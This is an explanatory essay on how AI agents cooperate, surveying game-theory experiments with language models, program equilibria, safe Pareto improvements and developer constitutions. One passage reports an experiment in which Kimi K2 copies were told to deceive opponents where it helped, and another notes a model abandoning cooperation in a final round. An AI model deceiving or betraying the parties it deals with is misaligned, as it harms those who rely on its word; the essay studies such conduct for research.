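A model's cooperation rate also doesn't reliably predict its successor's. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano), while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8 percent (Gemini 3). A partner who has learned to trust one version may therefore find that the next behaves very differently. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also didn't predict generosity in bargaining games, where the more cooperative models demanded about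 as much as the others.

The length of an agent's memory can affect cooperation as much as the choice of model. In one of the dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw only the previous round and 25 percent when it saw the last 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated about 100 percent of the time in both cases. The models answered without reasoning first, so these results may not hold for models that reason.

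Different models also do worse together than copies of one model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that pairs of copies made the best joint choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for mixed pairs. The drop was largest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, at 13 percentage points, and the most cooperative models lost the most.

Mutual cooperation can be lower between different models than between copies of the same model, even if neither model reacts to its partner. Suppose one model cooperates 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, whoever the partner is. Two copies of the first both cooperate in 81 percent of games and two copies of the second in 1 percent, for an average of 41 percent. In a mixed pair, both cooperate in only 9 percent of games. Lower cooperation between different models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they handle strangers badly.

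Some models cooperate in a single round if they think their partner is like them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0 to 100 percent. Six always defected at 0 percent, always cooperated at 100 percent, and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. That range includes the threshold of 5/7, or 71 percent, calculated earlier for embedded agents. But cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, and agents aren't given a similarity score for real partners.

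### Recall or reasoning

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce answers from its training data instead of reasoning about the game. Researchers change the numbers, the story or the names of the options to separate recall from reasoning.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B unnamed tables of random payoffs and asked for equilibrium strategies. The model solves textbook games perfectly, but it came close to equilibrium in only 34 percent of the two-by-two tables and 2 percent of the five-by-five ones, even counting the best of four attempts. Choosing the option with the best worst case succeeded in 72 and 28 percent, respectively. After training on small tables, the model succeeded on 61 percent of the five-by-five ones, so what it learned transferred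 to larger games. But these were zero-sum games, in which players cannot gain by cooperating, and Qwen3.5-9B is a small model.

The ultimatum game, a bargaining game, is a more relevant test. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often reject low offers, although accepting would earn them more. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the rules so that a player who refuses gets 40 points. That player should now reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it.

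Only one of the 12 models Bin Tareaf tested put its threshold in the right place, and it was the only one trained to reason. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three had no clear threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, listing the two options in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

That extreme case wasn't typical. Presenting the same information differently changed behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as the framing or group size, did so in 56 of 111. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in some of them. The results are good evidence that small models often misread a changed game, but they provide little evidence about the best models.

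The story around a game can change how much AI models cooperate, even when the payoffs stay the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that three models cooperated about 31 percentage points more when the story was about sharing with friends than when it was about business. This estimate comes from reconstructing previously published results. Responding differently to friends may be sensible, because a story can contain information, missing from the payoff table, about what a partner will do.

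Other tests found more stable behavior. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), changing the letters on the options hardly affected how well models inferred their opponent's strategy, although the models were biased toward some letters. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to take a shared resource or leave it. GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemma-4-31B almost always took it at most points in the game. Behavior depended more on the model than on the type of prompt or on what happened if nobody took the resource.

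Models that reason also respond to unfamiliar payoffs, though not always with the equilibrium strategy. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) changed Row's prizes in Matching Pennies. This shouldn't affect how Row plays in equilibrium, because Row's odds only have to keep Column indifferent. Six models, including versions of Gemini, Claude Haiku and Qwen, nevertheless chose the better-paid side more often, so they weren't just repeating the textbook answer of 50:50, even though that was the equilibrium.

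### Sharing a resource

Groups face a different problem when they share a resource that can run out. GovSim, a 2024 simulation, has language models share a fishery or a similar resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a simplified version in which a lake holds 100 fish. Each round, every agent privately decides how many to catch, and the remaining fish double, up to 100. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 fish are left, and the game lasts at most 12 rounds.

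Suppose there are five agents. If each catches 10 fish a round, 50 remain and double to 100, so the agents can fish for all 12 rounds and catch 600 in total. If each tries to catch 12, the lake starts the second round with 80 fish and the third with 40. The agents catch those 40 and end up with 160 in total.

The arithmetic is easy, yet only a few of the models in the original GovSim study kept the resource from running out. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models not working out the long-term effects of their catch. Newer models are better at arithmetic, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which reviews later experiments, concludes that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably lead to cooperation.

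In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and voted on rules they wrote as short computer programs. In the hardest version, the fishery could not support all five. Faced with this unfamiliar crisis, the agents proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down. It isn't obvious that they should have adopted these rules, since refusing to expel a partner can also be a form of cooperation.

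*Draining the Energy Commons* cites *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) as evidence that capable models can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. In that paper, an agent could help others by sending them information, without losing anything itself.

The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), tests more practical teamwork, such as checking a weaker model's work or refusing an unsafe shortcut. It scores a model only on tasks it can solve alone when it has all the information, so lack of ability alone doesn't explain a low score. All 19 models had clear weaknesses as teammates. More capable models generally did better, but models of nearly equal ability differed by up to 11 points.

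### Situations nobody foresaw

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning is poorly equipped for large worlds in general. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be quantified. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind self-play, usually assumes that an agent will face the same environment in use as in training. Developers train an agent on the problems they can anticipate and hope that it will cope with the rest. Lehman and colleagues warn that training hard against known risks may even make an agent worse at handling unknown ones, because it learns to act as if the assumptions behind its training always hold.

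Evolution keeps producing different kinds of organisms, and those that fail when something new happens die out. Zebra mussels from Europe, for example, thrived in North America's Great Lakes, which their ancestors had never encountered. A self-driving car trained only in the United States, however, seemed unlikely to cope with British roads, though human drivers manage it.

The agents that scored zero when someone moved the pot are an example of what Lehman and colleagues describe. Training in random kitchens solved that problem, but only because the designers knew that kitchens would vary. The training covered many more of the situations they anticipated, but it did not prepare the agents for a new recipe.

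Nobody trained language models specifically for Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, but they can read its rules, and one of them worked out the right threshold. General training on text and reasoning therefore helps in some situations that developers never considered, though it may help less as situations become less familiar. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that reasoning improved chess play, but that each unit of reasoning helped less in positions with few familiar patterns.

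None of these tests can settle whether Lehman and colleagues are right, because someone had to think of each situation to test it, even when it was new to the agent and its developers, as in the final round of the Concordia contest. The models of unawareness had the same limitation, since the modeler had to know about every move. Better evidence would come from records of how agents behaved in real use when something happened that neither developers nor testers had considered.

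### What the scores leave out

Almost all of these experiments are short and use points as rewards. A model loses nothing if it scores badly, so a high cooperation rate may not carry over to a negotiation in which its user could lose a company. Telling a model that the stakes are high does not change the actual consequences. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that a cooperation rate measured with one set of payoffs may reflect those payoffs and their framing more than any stable trait of the model.

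If an agent cooperates in 1,000 similar rounds, we can be fairly confident that it defects in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such rounds. But we don't know what it would do in a round where defecting earns a thousand times as much, and we wouldn't find out by running more of the same rounds. In each of the first nine rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games, but in the tenth it cooperated in none. A test that stopped after nine rounds would have missed this. In real use, an agent may get only one chance to profit from a betrayal, in a situation that no test included.

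## How could AI agents be designed to cooperate when their situations cannot be listed?

Cooperative AI studies whether existing agents cooperate and how to build agents that do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research agenda in four areas: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) concentrates on game theory and on abilities that software agents can have but people lack, such as meeting exact copies of themselves, reading each other's code and simulating each other.

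Both agendas include agents that read each other's code, and researchers in the same line of work have found a way for the people behind the agents to make conflicts less damaging. Other researchers start from institutions and ask whether agents can use norms to fill the gaps in their instructions, as people do. AI developers write down principles for their models and rely on the models' judgment in situations the principles don't cover. All these proposals reduce how much designers have to foresee, but designers still have to foresee some things.

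### Programs that read each other

Suppose Row and Column each submit a computer program to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The idea goes back to at least 1984.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs from the first section, two copies get 3 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Row doesn't have to foresee what Column might write, because the same test covers every possible program.

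However, the players must agree on the exact text beforehand. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space or uses equivalent wording, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI. Each fund's program might need code for its own causes, in which case the two could never be identical.

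Programs have the same problem as players in repeated games, because many different agreements can be equilibria, as Tennenholtz proved in a folk theorem for programs. For example, Row's program could cooperate 60 percent of the time while Column's always cooperates, with each defecting if the other's code differs from what was agreed. Row then averages 3.8 and Column 1.8. Column would rather have 3, but accepts because the alternative is 1.

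A program can avoid depending on the exact text by cooperating if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search long enough for a proof, although it may seem that each would have to prove something about the other's proof in an endless regress. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists. What the programs try to prove matters, because two programs that defect whenever they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will find a proof of mutual defection just as easily and both defect.

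Proofs are practical for short programs but not for most AI systems. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. Running the network to see what it does is much easier.

### Copying a simulated partner

Running the partner's program can lead to the endless loop of mutual simulation described earlier. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small fixed probability, say 1 percent, without looking at its partner. Otherwise, the program simulates how its partner would act toward it and copies that action.

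Suppose Row and Column both submit this program.

1. Row's program draws a random number. It misses the 1 percent chance, so it simulates Column's program.
2. The simulated Column program also misses, so it simulates Row's program.
3. This simulated Row program hits the 1 percent chance. It cooperates at once and simulates nobody.
4. The simulated Column program sees cooperation and copies it. Row's real program sees that and also cooperates.

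Column's real program runs its own chain, which may be a different length. In both chains, the last run cooperates and each run above it copies the move of the run below, so both real programs always cooperate. A chain contains 100 runs on average, and the chance that it goes past 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating.

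This is much like playing Tit for Tat against an imagined partner, with the 1 percent chance as the friendly first move. Because the program responds only to behavior, extra spaces in the code don't matter. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this program and the proof-seeking program cooperate with each other, even though they are built on different principles, and that neither player gains by switching.

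The method is harder to use with three players. If each program simulates both of the others 99 percent of the time, each run starts 1.98 more on average, so there are over 900 runs at the tenth level. Simulating one partner chosen at random doesn't always help, because a program that sees its partner defect can't tell whether the partner is cheating or punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs can then sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their minmax payoff. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach some outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

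Oesterheld's program also shares Tit for Tat's difficulty with new games. Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer has to supply an opening move and a suitable response to each move the partner might make. Designers therefore still need a list of moves, even though they don't need a list of partners. They also have to be able to run the partner's actual program, which few companies would hand over.

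AI agents may be able to cooperate with only partial information about each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only a belief about which program they are facing. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when this information was more accurate. More accurate information also increased cooperation in simulated populations where successful programs spread.

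### Language models as readers

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when random strings replaced every name in the code. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

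Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, each copy could read the other's last program and rewrite its own. Some copies had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which types would spread, the honest type and the deceptive type could each dominate a population in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over.

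The programs inspected their partner's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they responded mainly to past play. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, which supports cooperation even without access to code.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written as short documents in plain English instead of code. A language model read both players' documents, then applied the first player's strategy to decide whether that player would keep all 60 units or split them equally with the second. Every strategy played every other in both roles. The winner, Mirror, shared with exactly those who would share with it. Of the nine strategies, always sharing came second to last and never sharing came last.

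Mirror's rule is circular when Mirror plays against itself, because two copies follow it whether they both share or both take everything. The model that judged the games chose sharing. Two other leading models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with it on 78 and 79 of them. Glass points out that the cooperative reading came from the judging model and not from the strategy, so Mirror might do worse under a judge with a different disposition.

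Documents like these come closer to what a large world requires, since a rule like "share with those who would share with you" applies even to strategies its author never imagined. However, Glass's players could not break their word, because the model always followed the document. They also always faced the same two options, and everyone knew which one was generous.

### Replacing a conflict with a harmless one

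Players who can make binding agreements may still fail to reach one if they disagree about what would happen without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looked for agreements that players can accept without resolving that disagreement. Their players, called principals, send delegates to play for them and can jointly change the delegates' instructions. The change is a "safe Pareto improvement" if it leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played under the original instructions.

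In their story, two countries both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Suppose each country's delegate can send troops to claim it or hold back, with these illustrative payoffs.

| | Column sends troops | Column holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Row sends troops** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Row holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken. If each country expects the other to back down, each expects to get 2. Neither will then agree to toss a coin for the desert, because the toss is worth only 1 on average.

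The countries could instead agree to send unarmed survey teams. If both teams turn up, the countries share the oil without fighting and get 1 each. But with no danger of war, both delegates would always send a team, because that is now better whatever the other does. Both countries would get 1, and a country that had expected 2 would refuse the deal.

So the countries also tell their delegates to treat a meeting of the two teams as if it were a war worth −5. The delegates now face the same numbers as before and have no reason to play differently. The result changes only if they would have fought, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −5. Both countries can accept this even if they disagree about who would have backed down. If each delegate would have sent troops one time in six, which is an equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from about 0.83 to 1.

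The argument assumes that delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the partner does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. Finally, it assumes that each country can check that the other has sent an unarmed team and a delegate who fears the meeting as much as a war.

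That last condition is hard to meet with people, who would know that the danger was imaginary. It may be easier with AI delegates, if designers can set what the delegates care about and show those settings to the other side. But a country that knows clashes will be harmless has less reason to choose a cautious delegate. If both countries choose bolder ones, the delegates no longer play as they would have if clashes were harmful, and the guarantee fails.

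Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid false payoffs by improving the real ones. Their players first promise to take certain real actions and make certain payments, depending on the "token" moves they both write on paper. They then write those moves. In one example, two drivers, Players 1 and 2, choose between daring and swerving. Player 2 could also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0 if Player 1 dares, but Player 2 would never do this alone.

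| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only Player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only Player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game keeps its structure and nobody does worse in any row. For example, if only Player 1 writes "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 transfers 3 of its payoff of 8 to Player 2. If both write "dare", they must accept a 5/12 chance of a real crash, because a milder outcome would change how they play.

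In randomly generated games, such improvements existed much more often when players could pay each other. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to their tokens, an improvement exists in almost every game except those where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Nobody has to predict how the original game would have gone, which is an advantage in a large world. Agents could also look for an improvement when they face a new game, so designers don't have to list the games in advance. But someone has to know every move and what it is worth to each side. If a delegate finds a third way to seize the desert, the instructions may not cover it.

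*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes another replacement for war, in which a trusted simulator picks the winner with the same odds that a war would. Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each side, a war would cost each side 30, and both agree that Row has a 60 percent chance of winning. On average, war is worth 30 to Row and 10 to Column, while the simulation is worth 60 and 40. The simulation requires a different kind of knowledge, because it works only if both sides agree on the odds, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength.

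Clifton also warns that the power to make commitments can cause conflicts. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have reason to do it first. Agents that can read each other's code might race to adopt demands they can't withdraw. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that check what would happen if they followed their ordinary instructions and, if the result is wasteful, move together to an outcome that is better for both. Two programs could then keep their demands and still avoid the wasteful result, provided they can agree on which better outcome to choose.

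### An objective as an incomplete contract

Designers can't list everything an AI agent should care about, just as a buyer and seller can't write a contract that covers every possible event. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) makes this comparison. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't cover vases, while a human worker with the same instructions would walk around it.

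A worker's contract may not mention vases, but the worker knows that the employer, the other staff and a court would all read it as including a duty not to break things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work because culture and law supply these implied terms. They propose building AI that can work out what terms a community would read into its instructions, instead of trying to write a complete objective.

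Language models are trained on a lot of text about human norms, and most would probably recognize the norm about the vase. It is less clear whether AI agents can fill gaps in their dealings with each other. Few norms cover how long one purchasing agent should wait for another to check with its owner, or whether a promise binds an agent's next version. Some of the reasons people have for respecting implied terms may also not apply to an agent. It has no job to lose, and its owner can replace it with a fresh copy that has no reputation. Holding the owner responsible would restore some of the incentive, but this again relies on human institutions.

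Agents could write their own terms instead. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, models proposed contracts with payments and voted on them, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. But in a trust game, most models' proposals would have made cooperation an equilibrium only 50 to 67 percent of the time. These games had only a few known moves, so the contracts could cover every case. Agents may also reject new rules they need in a crisis, as in the failing fishery.

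*Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), by Sydney Levine and colleagues, proposes a way to decide cases that no norm covers. Contractualists hold that people should act in ways that everyone affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Asking everyone is slow, and even imagining the negotiation, as in virtual bargaining, takes effort. Levine and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI system approximate the agreement with a set of less demanding methods, and put in more effort where accuracy matters more.

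Suppose an agent loses 10 points for a mistake, nothing for following a familiar rule, and 1 point for working out what everyone would agree to, which still goes wrong 5 percent of the time.

| | Rule is wrong | Expected cost of the rule | Expected cost of working it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar case** | 2% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **Unfamiliar case** | 30% | 3 | 1.5 |

Under this proposal, an agent should follow the rule in familiar cases and think harder in unfamiliar ones. It has to recognize unfamiliar cases, but those that cause the most trouble often look routine. It also has to know who is affected and what they want. Two agents that imagine the same negotiation may still reach different answers if each gives more weight to its own user. The proposal describes what a good agent would do but leaves most of the work of building one to others.

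### Judgment and firm rules

AI companies already rely on their models' judgment for cases they can't foresee. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally emphasizes good values and judgment over strict rules, and gives reasons for the rules it does contain. In the terms used earlier, it consists mostly of standards. It also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

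Anthropic's constitution for Claude says fairly little about other AI agents. Claude should treat instructions from agents it isn't working for as information rather than orders. It should be courteous to such agents if they are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of hostile ones. When negotiating for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing the other side's interests. It should also refuse to join other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text or tool outputs, which would cover many messages from outside agents.

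These principles can guide a model through a negotiation that its developers never imagined. But they don't settle what a fair division would be or when a partner has broken an agreement, the questions on which buyers and sellers disagreed in Gibbons and colleagues' experiment. Two models with different developers may also apply "honest and considerate" differently. A developer who wants them to cooperate has to know that they interpret the phrase similarly enough, and can't establish that by reading both documents.

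Firm rules have advantages, several of which Anthropic's constitution acknowledges. They make a model's behavior easier to predict and violations easier to detect, and a clever partner can't argue the model out of them. Predictability is especially valuable in cooperation, because a partner can rely on "never reveal a confidential bid" without knowing how the model thinks. A model that weighs each case might reveal the bid for what seems a good reason. Errors of judgment also spread further in AI than among people, because thousands of copies of a model may make the same mistake on the same day. A bad rule would also affect every copy, but people can read the rule and find the mistake beforehand.

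Agents with good values may still fail to cooperate. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own half is the worse one or 2 if the halves are equal. Both therefore care about quality, as their designers wanted, and get 9 each if both choose 7. But either can get 10 by choosing 6 while the other stays at 7. As in the travelers' game, the only equilibrium is the lowest choice, so both choose 0 and get 2 each.

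A firm rule would prevent most of this loss. If one agent always delivers 7, its partner does best by choosing 6, and the service is nearly as good as it could be. The agent with the rule gets 6 instead of 2, although its partner gets 10. The agent's designers could write this rule because they knew what quality meant in this service and that higher quality was always better.
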